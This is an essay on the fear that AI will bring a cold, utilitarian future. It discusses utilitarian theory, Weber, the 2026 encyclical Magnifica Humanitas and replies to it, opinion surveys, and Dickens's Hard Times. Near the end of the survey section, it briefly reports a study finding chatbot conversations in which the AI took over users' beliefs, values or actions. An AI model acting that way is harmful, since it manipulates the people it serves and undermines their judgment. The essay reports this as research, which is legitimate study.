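# The worry that AI will bring a cold, utilitarian future

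## What the worry says and what "utilitarian" means

Many people fear that advanced technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), will bring "a cold, utilitarian future" in which society runs for efficiency and leaves no room for human values. The fear is older than computers. Victorian novelists wrote about it, the German sociologist Max Weber based much of his account of modern history on a similar fear, and it appeared in a papal encyclical on AI in 2026. People have meant different things by it, and the word "utilitarian" is itself ambiguous. It can describe a plain, functional style or refer to a moral theory whose only aim is that lives go well.

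### Three claims in one phrase

Someone who talks of a cold, utilitarian future may mean that machines judge without feeling. An AI system that picks a target or turns down a loan has no pity and has never been subject to such a decision. *Artificial intelligence must not be allowed to replace the imperfection of human empathy*, published in The Conversation, makes this complaint using the example of automated weapons, which it describes as carrying maxims such as "productivity" and "efficiency" into battle.

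That example is already close to another claim, that society will come to value only efficiency. In this version, the problem is what people and institutions reward, regardless of who or what makes the decisions. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The fight to gain first mover and network effects advantages is on* doubts that "values beyond efficiency, novelty and profit" will prevail in AI by 2040.

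Others worry that love, dignity and meaning will disappear from the future altogether. *Losing the Future* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that the main reason to expect some feature of minds to still exist in the distant future is that something actively wants it to. Happiness and care for other people would therefore be at risk in a world run by something that did not want them for their own sake. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) describes a more immediate loss, arguing that talk of "superhuman" AI implicitly erases what matters most about being human.

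Any one of these claims could be true while the other two were false. A blood test feels nothing, yet a humane hospital can use it well. A company of kind people can pursue only profit. An AI system with strong feelings, if such a thing is possible, could fill the world with what it loved and leave out everything humans love. So proof that chatbots lack empathy would be weak evidence about what the economy will reward in twenty years.

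### The word and the theory

In everyday English, "utilitarian" describes things such as clothes and buildings. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries defines it as "designed to be useful and practical rather than attractive" and lists the philosophical sense separately. Merriam-Webster quotes a fashion writer who said in March 2026 that lip balms had outgrown their "purely utilitarian roots". It dates the noun to 1781 and the adjective to 1802. *Introduction to Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook sympathetic to the theory, calls the clinical-sounding name regrettable because people easily confuse utilitarianism with "joyless functionality" or plain selfishness.

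Current writing about AI uses both senses. Lee (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Global Institute co-head*, hopes that a world redesigned for machines will relieve people of "utilitarian burden", meaning drudgery, and let them recover something more human. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* uses the word in the sense of the moral theory when it warns that many people who work on AI lean towards a utilitarian worldview.

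In that second sense, utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. Its classic proponents were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. The theory has several parts, and a critic may object to one and accept the rest.

Utilitarianism starts from the idea that only results count, which philosophers call consequentialism. On this view, breaking a promise is wrong only because of how it affects people, not because someone gave their word. Consequentialism alone doesn't specify which results are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry mentions the absurd theory that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas, and even that theory is consequentialist. A machine could therefore pursue results relentlessly without being utilitarian.

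What makes the theory utilitarian is the further claim that wellbeing is the only result that matters in itself. Equality, beauty and an untouched forest matter so far as they make somebody's life go better. The theory then adds the wellbeing up:

W = u1 + u2 + ... + un

Here u1 is the wellbeing of the first individual, u2 is that of the second, and n is the number of individuals, including animals. The best outcome is the one with the largest W.

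Adding up wellbeing across people, or aggregation, has consequences that many people find hard to accept. *Types of Utilitarianism*, from the same textbook, gives the example of choosing between saving one life and sparing a crowd a mild headache. If the crowd is large enough, a utilitarian prevents the headaches. The chapter argues in defence that most people already accept such trade-offs. For example, hardly anyone wants very low speed limits, even though they would save lives, because they would inconvenience so many drivers.

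Each u also has the same weight in the sum, whether it belongs to a stranger or to the decision-maker's own child, a property called impartiality. The sum gives no extra weight to people who are badly off, so one more unit of wellbeing for a miserable person counts as much as one more unit for a happy one. A change can also benefit most people and still lower W, contrary to what the slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" suggests. If 60 people gain one unit each and 40 lose two each, W falls by 20.

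Another choice is how to treat n, the number of individuals. On the total version of the theory, a world also improves when it gains new individuals with good lives. Twenty people at 5 units each (W = 100) are better than ten people at 8 (W = 80), even though the average is lower. This matters a great deal once someone proposes to build new kinds of minds. From here on, "utilitarianism" means the total version unless otherwise stated.

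Utilitarians disagree about what u measures. Hedonists such as Bentham hold that it measures pleasure minus pain. The standard objection is the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users all the pleasure of having friends and achievements through a perfect illusion. If pleasure were all that mattered, refusing the machine would seem irrational, but it does not. Preference utilitarians say instead that wellbeing consists in getting what one wants. Most people want actual friends, which the machine does not provide. This view has difficulties too, because people also want things out of ignorance or depression. For example, a man may want to drink a glass of acid because he thinks it is beer.

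The dispute is relevant to the fear that love and meaning will vanish. A hedonist has no objection in principle to a future of contented people in machines, but a preference utilitarian usually does. Some consequentialists count friendship, knowledge or freedom as good in themselves, though not everyone would call them utilitarians.

As *Types of Utilitarianism* explains, utilitarians treat the sum as the standard for whether acts are better or worse, but almost all of them advise against using it to make everyday decisions. They give this advice because people who calculate make mistakes or get stuck, and do better by following ordinary rules against lying, stealing and killing. The theory therefore doesn't fit the picture of the utilitarian as a tireless calculator well. But a machine that calculated quickly and accurately would have less reason to follow the advice, so the worry about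 utilitarian machines is to that extent more reasonable than the worry about utilitarian people.

The main rival is deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and rights as well as, or instead of, their results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) entry illustrates the difference with a surgeon who has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save them. Under consequentialism, if nothing else is at stake, the surgeon should kill the one. Most deontologists say the surgeon may not, however good the result, even to prevent five other killings. They also say people are sometimes permitted to act in ways that don't produce the best result, so a parent may save their own child rather than two strangers.

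McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, note that some less strict deontologists allow a constraint to be broken when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. But even this moderate view leaves room for loyalties that need not be justified by their effect on total well-being. Here the charge of coldness has some force against utilitarianism. A utilitarian can find good practical reasons to favour family and friends, but critics find it alienating that utilitarianism requires such reasons at all.

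### Efficiency and instrumental reason

Efficiency is a much simpler idea than any of these. It means getting more of a chosen output from a given input, whether or not that output is worth having. Both a bakery and a gang of fraudsters can be efficient.

Instrumental reason is reasoning about the best means to an end without examining the end. The idea comes mostly from Weber (1864–1920), who distinguished two ways of acting rationally. In *Zweckrationalität*, or instrumental rationality, a person looks for whatever means will bring about a practical result. In *Wertrationalität*, or value rationality, a person does what duty, honour or faith demands for its own sake, regardless of the chances of success. In *Weber on social action, rationality, & political ethics* (2005), Weintraub and Soares quote the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who described instrumental rationality as "maximizing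 results at minimum cost". They add that instrumental rationality allows any means that work, while value rationality prescribes some means and prohibits others.

Weber's instrumental reasoner is more sensible than the caricature. Parsons explains in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, his translation of part of Weber's main work, that this person has several values and holds back on one when pursuing it would sacrifice too much of the others. The value-rational person serves a single absolute value, whatever the sacrifice. A machine that pursued one number regardless of everything else would combine the two types, because it would hold its end fixed like the value-rational person and be open about means like the instrumental reasoner. Critics of technology mostly have in mind a narrower reasoner than Weber's, one who takes the end as given and never reexamines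 it.

Weber thought that instrumental rationality was spreading through all of Western life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007) entry divides the process into growing knowledge, impersonality and control. Factories turn workers into figures in an account book, and officials apply rules "without anger or passion". Weber saw a benefit in this, since people can plan their lives better when courts and offices are predictable. But he also thought it could make each person a "cog in a machine", trapped in what his English readers know as the iron cage. He was writing about clerks and ledgers, so on his account the coldness that people now fear from AI was well under way before there were computers.

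Like instrumental reason, utilitarianism does not rule out any means in itself. But utilitarianism also specifies which end to pursue, and that difference can reverse a decision.

### Three answers to one decision

Suppose a town of 1,000 people runs a care home for ten elderly residents and has given each of them a written promise of a place there for life. Keeping the home open costs $400,000 a year. The town could instead move the ten to a crowded institution far away for $200,000. Or it could move them there and spend another $400,000 on a clinic in the old building. The present situation counts as zero, and the figures for the townspeople include any change in their taxes.

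| Option | Yearly cost | Each of 10 residents | Each of 1,000 townspeople | Change in W | Keeps the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the residents | $200,000 | −20 | +0.1 | −100 | No |
| Move them and open a clinic | $600,000 | −20 | +1 | +800 | No |
| Keep the home open | $400,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

An official whose job is to provide ten beds as cheaply as possible moves the residents and does nothing more. That is the efficient choice, but the utilitarian ranks it the worst of the three. The utilitarian opens the clinic because, although each townsperson gains only a twentieth of what a resident loses, there are a hundred times as many townspeople. The deontologist keeps the home open because the residents have a right to it, and the lack of a clinic is not catastrophic enough to override that right.

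The utilitarian's answer depends on the figures. If the clinic were worth 0.15 to each townsperson instead of 1, its total would be −200 + 150 = −50, and the utilitarian would keep the home open as well. They would also do so if no longer being able to trust the town's word harmed people enough. The units are the least certain part, since philosophers still have no agreed way to compare one person's wellbeing with another's.

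An efficient society is therefore utilitarian only if it produces wellbeing efficiently, whereas the official was efficient with beds. Utilitarianism is still open to objection, because ten old people also lose their home under the clinic plan, which is right by utilitarian standards.

### What each case can settle

The distinctions above apply to eight cases. With the papal encyclical of 2026 and the response to it, the question is whether the popes' target, which they call the technocratic paradigm, is utilitarianism or something else. *Hard Times* and *Brave New World* depict societies that readers call utilitarian, which raises the question of whether a utilitarian would want to live in either. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some judgments do not belong to machines, and the question is whether his argument still holds when chatbots sound warm. Experiments with trolley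 problems, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save several, can show whether people expect machines to be utilitarian and whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, actually are. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a test of what automated efficiency does to people when nobody builds in mercy. Two more abstract cases concern how human goods could disappear without anyone choosing it, either because an AI system has an incomplete goal or because competition punishes whoever spends resources on things that are not efficient. The dispute over utilitarians in AI companies is the only case in which the moral theory itself is accused. AI Frontiers published the charge that maximising total wellbeing could end in a recommendation to replace humans with AIs.

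## The 2026 papal encyclical on AI and the response to it

Pope Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), on 25 May 2026. It is about protecting the human person in an age of AI. He had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, Vatican, 2026). In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII defended factory workers' claims to a living wage and their own unions. Leo XIV has said he chose his name partly because AI raises similar questions about labour and dignity.

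The encyclical is the fullest recent public statement of the worry. It has five chapters and 245 numbered points, according to LaPresse (2026). Leo presents AI as a choice about what people are building, with a new Tower of Babel as the bad option, and writes of "an urgent duty to remain profoundly human".

### From efficiency to sacrifice

The relevant argument runs from paragraph 92 to 120 and begins with Leo's claim that efficiency has become the standard for everything (92 to 94). A society that made efficiency its final standard would have stopped asking what its hospitals and schools are for. They do still need to be efficient, since money wasted on one patient cannot be used to treat another.

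Leo then criticizes institutions that delegate decisions about people to systems without mercy (102 to 104). His predecessor Francis gave a similar warning in his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2024, against letting algorithms push aside compassion and forgiveness or take away a person's chance to change and leave the past behind. Showing mercy means treating someone better than the rules or their record require. Programmers can write exceptions only for situations that somebody foresaw, but a merciful official matters most in unforeseen ones. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-documented test of this point.

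Paragraph 107 deals with "alignment", AI researchers' word for getting a system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Leo holds that alignment alone is not enough, a view that is easy to defend without theology. If an insurer wanted to refuse every claim it legally could, a perfectly aligned system would refuse them all. Some researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to mean agreement with human values, but someone still has to decide whose values to use and who may change them later.

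In paragraphs 112 to 114, Leo objects to treating people as projects to be optimised. Catholic teaching has always approved of medicine and schooling, so he can hardly be objecting to improvement itself. A parent may want a child to read better without thinking of the child as a reading score. Leo also criticises talk of "necessary sacrifices" (117), which people use to excuse harm to some for the sake of progress for others. Paragraph 120 concerns suffering and love, which are hard to separate because anyone who loves another person can be hurt by that person's illness or death.

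### The technocratic paradigm

Much of this diagnosis predates current AI systems. Its main source is *Laudato Si’* (Francis, 2015), an encyclical mostly about the environment. Francis blamed ecological damage on what he called the technocratic paradigm, a "one-dimensional" way of thinking in which a person sees the world as raw material and sets out to control it (106). The method works well in a laboratory, but he thought it was a mistake to extend it to the whole of life, including politics and the economy. He said businesses welcome each new technology for the profit in it and give little thought to the harm (109). He also worried that people with the technical knowledge, and above all the money to use it, had gained dominance over everyone else without being taught to use that power well (104).

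Francis was not hostile to machines. He expressed gratitude for advances in medicine and engineering, and he said that nobody was proposing a return to the Stone Age (114). Benedict XVI was not hostile to machines either, although he wrote in 2009 that development fails when "the sole criterion of truth is efficiency and utility". *Technocratic Paradigms in Recent Encyclicals*, a commentary that compares the two popes, points out that both praise what innovation has done for human wellbeing but reject technical thinking cut off from moral reflection.

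In 2023 Francis applied the idea to AI directly. In *A Growing Technocratic Paradigm*, he wrote that the paradigm is, deep down, the belief that goodness and truth follow automatically from technological and economic power. He added that the newest technologies, including AI, start from the notion of a human being without limits. Leo continues that thought in his paragraphs on optimisation.

### How much of this is about utilitarianism

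These papal texts use "utility" to mean usefulness, whereas Bentham used it to mean happiness. The first step of Leo's argument therefore criticizes something closer to Weber's instrumental reason, not utilitarianism. Francis's complaint about profit doesn't apply to utilitarianism either. A utilitarian has as much reason as a pope to object when a company makes money by poisoning a river, and arguably more reason to care about the harm to the fish.

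Mercy is a less obvious case. Bentham thought all punishment was an evil in itself, which the state may inflict only to prevent a greater evil. A utilitarian does not punish people just because they deserve it, and will let an offender off whenever leniency does more good than harm. That is in some ways a more merciful starting point than the ordinary one. But the mercy is conditional, and a utilitarian will refuse to pardon a sympathetic cheat if the pardon would encourage enough others to cheat.

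The paragraph on alignment is about who chooses the goals, which is a question of power more than moral theory. Most of what the paragraphs on optimisation describe could come from a fitness app, an ambitious school or an employer. But total utilitarianism would in principle allow changing people, even drastically, if wellbeing rose as a result. The dispute about utilitarians in AI companies depends on how far that reasoning goes.

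The real disagreement between Leo and the utilitarian is over "necessary sacrifices". A utilitarian cannot rule out trades like closing the care home for the sake of a clinic. But nearly everyone accepts some trades of this kind, as with speed limits, and people who talk of necessary sacrifices seldom weigh the gains and losses honestly. They tend to count distant gains at full value on thin evidence, while the losses come early and fall on people who had no say. A careful utilitarian would probably side with Leo in many real cases, though for a reason Leo would find inadequate.

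His own reason is that human beings have a dignity that God gave them and that Christ revealed in full. Readers who reject this premise can often keep the conclusion. Kant, for example, argued from reason alone that nobody may treat a person merely as a means, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) affirms human dignity without mentioning God. This is harder with suffering. Catholics traditionally believe that human suffering can share in the redemptive suffering of Christ, which someone outside the faith has no reason to accept. The weaker claim, that a life safe from all grief would also lack love, needs no religion, and Huxley built much of *Brave New World* on it. An atheist can accept it and still want all available pain relief, as most Catholics do.

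Leo also writes that no machine will ever replace humanity "in its splendour". This is close to certain if the human soul comes from God, but it could turn out to be wrong if minds are physical processes.

### An AI developer's reply

One reply came from Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who spoke alongside the pope at the launch. He leads the company's research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Fortune (2026) called him a curious choice of speaker because he is a self-declared atheist and a billionaire.

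In his speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah said that AI models are "not the cold, calculating robots we were promised". Developers grow them from an enormous amount of human writing, and he compared the result to bringing a fictional character to life. His team has found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", though he said he does not know what this means. A state can function like grief by shaping what the model writes next, whether or not the model feels anything. Even if models do have feelings, people could still use them in cold ways, such as to refuse insurance claims.

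Olah said that every leading AI lab, including his own, Anthropic, operates under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. Labs need to make money and stay at the forefront of research, governments compete with one another, and the people involved are proud and ambitious. Sincere intentions do not remove these pressures. Anthropic alone has raised $65 billion in a single funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion.

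This is a sympathetic but serious correction to the popes. The technocratic paradigm is a way of thinking, and the natural remedy for a bad way of thinking is persuasion, but incentives still affect people who have been persuaded. An executive who agreed with every paragraph of *Magnifica Humanitas* would still lose customers to a rival that released a cheaper product first. Olah's remedy was outside critics "that the incentives cannot bend". Critics can embarrass a company but cannot make it give up revenue, so his diagnosis seems to call for something stronger, such as law.

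He asked the Church three questions. Two were about the nature of the models and what a flourishing family or society would look like once AI is everywhere. The other was how to share the gains with poor countries if AI displaces labour on a very large scale while a few rich nations do most of the development. "We do not have a mechanism for this," he said.

### The case for growth

Other people in Silicon Valley have been less respectful. In November 2025, half a year before the encyclical, Leo wrote on X that the builders of AI should cultivate moral discernment. The investor Marc Andreessen answered with a mocking meme, which he deleted after criticism. He had already argued the opposing view in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which is still its best-known statement.

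Andreessen holds that nearly everything good in material life comes from growth, and that growth now comes mainly from technology. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down would cause deaths it could have prevented, which he calls a form of murder. He answers the charge of coldness with an idea from the economist David Friedman, that people do things for each other out of love, for money or under force, and says that "love doesn't scale". He argues that a market can feed eight billion people even though nobody can love that many. He admits that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it.

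A good deal of historical evidence supports him. The United Nations estimates that about one child in 11 died before the age of five in 1990, and about one in 27 in 2022. Vaccines, cheap food and better sanitation account for much of the decline, and delivering them required efficient factories and supply chains. The decline is a reason to doubt that efficiency is the enemy of compassion.

The popes do not quite think that, and the figures don't settle their main question. Vaccination programs use efficient methods for an end that almost everybody shares, but the same methods can deliver gambling apps to teenagers. Andreessen would reply that customers choose the ends by deciding what to buy. That argument works better for bread than for clean air or a parole hearing, which people don't buy individually.

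Andreessen's argument is also weak on distribution. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, while the rest goes to society. Nordhaus studied the American economy in the second half of the twentieth century, when most adults could earn a wage and so buy what the innovators made. His estimate cannot show what would happen to people whose labour nobody needed, or to countries with no AI industry, which is the problem Olah said was unsolved.

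Andreessen counts lives, and he treats a death that somebody failed to prevent as a kind of murder, which is a consequentialist view that most deontologists would reject. But he opposes a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals, when they were meant to be useful and productive. A utilitarian would first ask whether the recipients were better off. Andreessen ties human worth to output, which is much closer to the attitude Leo criticises than anything in Bentham is.

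Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a newer and gentler version of the optimistic case in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s, but that people would still love their families, make things and swim in lakes. On this view, people who worry about a cold future mistake a change in how work gets done for a change in what people care about. Altman may be right, but he gave little argument for the disputed part of his prediction, that people will go on living this way.

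### Similar complaints without the encyclical

A group in Washington reached many of Leo's conclusions by a different argument. In February 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a right-leaning think tank, set up a 19-member Council on AI Ethics. The New Atlantis published the council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), that summer. Its philosophy is only loosely secular. Several council members are theologians, and the principal author, Brian Boyd, is also the US faith liaison of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI risk. But the argument starts from human nature and does not require the reader to accept revelation. The bioethicist Nancy Berlinger, who commented on a draft, describes the document's shared assumptions in The Hastings Center's *Don’t Settle for Plastic Flowers*. They include the importance of habits and embodied care, and opposition to "expressly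 transhuman or posthuman ideologies".

Boyd says that people in earlier ages would have responded to today's praise of efficiency by asking, "Efficient to what end?" He contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's view of knowledge as a competitive tool with Frederick Douglass's view of it as part of what a human life is for. Zuckerberg told investors in 2025 that people without AI glasses would probably be at a "cognitive disadvantage" compared with those they work or compete with. Douglass, speaking in 1894 at a school for the descendants of freed slaves, described education as the means of freedom.

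The document also uses the word "utilitarian", in its everyday sense, to describe the "machine-powered schooling" of the Alpha School movement, which uses AI-generated lesson plans and aims to teach twice the usual material in two hours a day. Boyd fairly quotes a challenge from the journalist Jeremy Stern, who asks on what principle anyone would stop such schools if they made children happy, raised their test scores and let poor children show that they are as able as rich ones. Boyd answers indirectly, relying on the business professor Ethan Mollick's worry that people who never master a subject cannot check what the machine tells them. That is a good practical objection, but it would no longer apply if Alpha's pupils did master their subjects. Boyd would then need to argue that how a child learns matters apart from the result, which he suggests elsewhere but does not argue here.

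Two of the stories in The New Atlantis support opposite conclusions. One is about Calvin Alexander, who was seventy, nearly blind and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence in Louisiana on drug charges. He had a clean disciplinary record and a parole hearing two months away when prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible, because his score on a risk-assessment system called TIGER was too high. The state had introduced TIGER to find out which released prisoners needed help with addiction or job training, but from 2024 the score alone decided who got a hearing. Alexander had broken parole decades earlier, and officials told him that nothing he did now could change his score.

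This is very close to what Leo describes in paragraphs 102 to 104. But it required no advance in AI. TIGER is a simple formula, and people in Louisiana decided to take away the parole board's discretion. More empathetic software would not have helped Alexander unless the state had also given somebody the authority to make an exception.

The other story is about Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame. Delivery robots let her eat without depending on "the kindness of friends or strangers" for every meal. ChatGPT wrote practice problems in a format her screen reader could handle, and she passed science and mathematics courses that had been inaccessible to her. Boyd is uneasy about a society in which "the cold dependability of machines" replaces kindness, though he concedes that refusing the trade would seem churlish. The case for accepting it is stronger than he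 allows, because having to ask for help at every meal can be humiliating, and Simon still went out to eat with her friends. Machines without feelings made her more independent and, as far as she reports, did not leave her with less company.

Other commentators in 2026 were more critical. *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026), a critique from the left in Jacobin, calls the short-term productivity gains "difficult to dispute" but warns that users gradually lose the capacity for independent thought. A writer in Compact interprets Americans' distrust of AI as a half-articulate sense that its wide adoption is incompatible with a free society. If that is correct, Leo's call for discernment is too mild, because there would be no good way to adopt AI widely. Simon's experience is evidence against such a sweeping claim, though it has little bearing on surveillance or political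 power.

### What surveys have found

Whether the public shares the worry depends partly on how pollsters ask. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how concerned they were about each of a list of possible harms, and it published the results in April 2025. Of these adults, 57% were extremely or very concerned about "less connection between people", compared with 56% for job losses and 66% for inaccurate information. Pew also surveyed roughly 1,000 AI experts, of whom only 37% were that concerned about human connection and 25% about jobs.

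A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025 produced a similar ranking of worries. Among respondents, 77% worried about political chaos and 71% about permanent job losses, while about two thirds feared that people would give up relationships with one another for AI companions.

Pew's survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025 is more informative, because some of its questions let people answer in their own words. Of those surveyed, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high. When Pew asked them why, the most common kind of answer, given by 27% of them, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Misinformation, loss of control and unemployment were all less common answers. So the worry ranks behind misinformation when people are given a list, and first when they name the danger themselves. But 27% of 57% is only about 15% of all adults, and Pew's category combines loneliness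 with laziness and poor thinking, so some of those respondents were more afraid of people becoming lazy or thinking poorly than of a cold future.

In the same survey, half of the respondents expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5% expected it to make them better. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than those over 65, so nostalgia is unlikely to fully explain the pessimism.

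Pew also asked where AI should play a role. About two thirds of respondents wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three quarters wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith. Around seven in ten accepted at least a small role for AI in searching for fraud in benefit claims. People seem more opposed to AI in the parts of life where the idea of a machine is most distasteful than in government offices, where a merciless system can take away someone's income.

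Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center also found pessimism among experts. In early 2025, it asked about 300 of them how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. They expected mostly negative effects on nine, including empathy, moral judgment and the sense of purpose. The centre chose whom to invite, so the results apply only to this group.

None of these polls included a question about whether society would come to value only efficiency, or used the word "dignity". They also measured expectations rather than behaviour. For evidence of behaviour, The New Atlantis cites an Anthropic study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that the chatbot was taking over a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found the potential for severe cases in about one in every few thousand conversations, and mild cases in about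 one in 60. Those rates are low, but with very many conversations a week they would still amount to a large number of people.

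## Hard Times and Brave New World: two utilitarian societies in fiction

Critics began linking utilitarianism with machinery while Bentham was still alive. In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle argued that Britain had entered a "Mechanical Age". He was less troubled by steam engines than by his belief that people had "grown mechanical in head and in heart". He wrote that schools taught children in bulk by a fixed method and that religious societies relied on committees and public dinners. He called philosophers "Logic mills", grinding out causes and effects without love or hatred.

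Carlyle was grateful that a given amount of labour now fed, clothed and housed people better, but he noticed that the new wealth was driving rich and poor further apart. He complained that people had become good at "adapting means to ends" but had lost interest in anything they couldn't calculate. Weber later described much the same thing as instrumental rationality. Carlyle partly blamed Bentham, who he thought taught that happiness depends entirely on outward circumstances, so that a country with good laws would need nothing else. He joked that Bentham's followers could supply a legal code more easily than a tailor supplies breeches, because they didn't have to measure the people first.

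Carlyle also wrote that virtue had turned into "a calculation of the Profitable", which confuses self-interest with utilitarianism. Someone who is honest because it benefits him is looking after himself, whereas a utilitarian has to count everyone's happiness equally. The confusion is somewhat understandable, because Bentham thought that most people follow their own interests most of the time. He wanted laws that would make good behavior serve those interests, but a lawmaker can plan for selfish citizens without approving of selfishness.

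The American Interest (2012) describes Carlyle's essay as a diagnosis that Dickens, George Eliot and other Victorian novelists later expanded on. Dickens openly acknowledged Carlyle's influence by dedicating *Hard Times* (1854) to him.

### Sissy Jupe's wrong answers

*Hard Times* takes place in Coketown, an invented mill town. Thomas Gradgrind, "a man of facts and calculations", runs a model school there and forbids the pupils to imagine anything. Sissy Jupe has grown up among circus horses but cannot define a horse to his satisfaction. A boy called Bitzer gives the definition he wants, which begins "Quadruped. Graminivorous. Forty teeth".

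Sissy later tells Gradgrind's daughter Louisa about three answers that her teacher, Mr M'Choakumchild, marked wrong. He had asked whether a nation with fifty millions of money was prosperous, and she said she couldn't know unless she knew who had got the money. When he described a town of a million people in which only 25 starved to death in the streets in a year, she said it must be "just as hard upon those who were starved", however many others there were. Finally he asked what percentage it was if 500 out of 100,000 sea travellers drowned or burned to death, and she said the percentage was nothing to the relations and friends of the dead.

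A utilitarian would agree with much of what she said about the town. Suppose each person who starves loses L units of wellbeing. The total loss from 25 deaths is 25L whether the town has one million people or ten million. M'Choakumchild was interested in the proportion, 0.0025%, which is not part of the utilitarian sum. In a city of ten million, the same proportion would mean 250 deaths, which would be ten times as bad. A loaf of bread also does far more good to a starving person than to anyone else, so a utilitarian in charge of a rich town would normally feed the 25 at once.

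Sissy's answer becomes an objection to aggregation when other people gain from leaving the 25 to starve. Suppose the town can save them only through a tax, and that without the tax each of the other 999,975 residents is better off by g. The utilitarian lets the 25 starve if

999,975 × g > 25 × L

which is true whenever g is more than about one forty-thousandth of L. Sissy also mentioned a population of "a million million". With that many people, a gain of one forty-billionth of L would be enough. The size of the crowd makes no difference to how bad it is to starve, but it can decide whether a utilitarian prevents it. Sissy's reply suggests that it should not, because nobody ever enjoys the crowd's total gain. Each resident gets a trivial benefit, and each of the 25 loses everything. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls made this a standard objection to utilitarianism, which he said does not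 take seriously the distinction between persons.

Sissy's view is also hard to live by if it has no limits. The money that Coketown's families spend at the circus could keep somebody alive, yet hardly anyone thinks the circus should close until nobody is dying of poverty, and Dickens certainly didn't. On a more moderate view, trivial benefits can never add up to outweigh a death, but larger ones can. Its defenders then have to say how large a benefit must be before it counts, and they have not agreed.

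### Whether Gradgrind is a utilitarian

Gradgrind measures many things, but rarely happiness. When the manufacturer Josiah Bounderby wants to marry Gradgrind's daughter Louisa, who is about thirty years younger, Gradgrind goes through the statistics on marriages between people of unequal ages, including some from China. Louisa asks whether he thinks she loves Bounderby, and he doesn't know what to say. The marriage makes her miserable, and a utilitarian would have started by asking whether that was likely.

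His teaching also produces egoists. His son Tom, whom Dickens calls a "triumph of calculation which is usually at work on number one", robs Bounderby's bank and later excuses himself by saying that, out of so many people in positions of trust, a certain number will always be dishonest. Bitzer catches Tom and refuses to let him go, because he expects to get Tom's job. Neither gives a stranger's wellbeing the same weight as his own, which is what impartiality requires.

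Sissy comes closer to utilitarianism than her teachers do. Asked for the first principle of political economy, she replies, "To do unto others as I would that they should do unto me", which they find absurd. Seven years after *Hard Times* appeared, John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that the same rule contains the complete spirit of the ethics of utility.

Much of Dickens's case against Gradgrind depends on the results of his system, which makes Louisa unhappy and Tom a thief. A utilitarian would condemn it for the same reasons. Dickens was really attacking both the habit of trusting whatever is easy to count and an economics based on the assumption that everyone is selfish.

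Dickens did have some actual utilitarians to complain about. Edwin Chadwick, who had been Bentham's secretary, helped design the Poor Law of 1834. Its designers deliberately made life in the workhouse worse than the life of the poorest independent labourer, so that only desperate people would ask for help. The argument was utilitarian in style, since the suffering inside was supposed to prevent greater harm outside, and it was also cruel. Chadwick argued the same way for sewers and clean water, which saved a great many lives.

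### Bentham's aims and Mill's revision

Bentham came to philosophy through his anger at a fraud. According to Mill's *Bentham* (1838), he was training as a lawyer when he learned that clients had to pay for three appointments with a court official and received only one. Every lawyer knew about the practice, but Bentham refused to accept it. Mill calls him "the great questioner of things established". Bentham also argued that the law should protect animals because they can suffer, and he wrote against the punishment of homosexuality, though he did not dare to publish those papers. He took up several of these humane causes long before most other humane people did.

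According to Mill, Bentham did not take for granted that even murder and robbery are harmful. He set out to prove that the victim's suffering usually outweighs the offender's pleasure, then added the neighbours' alarm and the discouragement to honest work as further harms. Mill defended this way of arguing as good practice for harder questions, but a comic novelist could easily make fun of it.

Mill wrote that Bentham "failed in deriving light from other minds". Mill thought Bentham had lived a sheltered life and struggled to imagine feelings he did not share, so his picture of human nature left out much of what moves people, such as honour, the love of beauty and the wish to become a better person.

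Mill knew about that gap from experience. His father, James Mill, was Bentham's close ally and had planned the boy's upbringing from birth, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*. Mill started Greek at three. At twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. In his *Autobiography*, quoted in Liberty Fund's *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he wrote that his "irrepressible self-consciousness distinctly answered, 'No!'" Wordsworth's poetry helped him recover. The story closely resembles Louisa Gradgrind's, although Dickens could not have taken it from the *Autobiography*, which came out in 1873.

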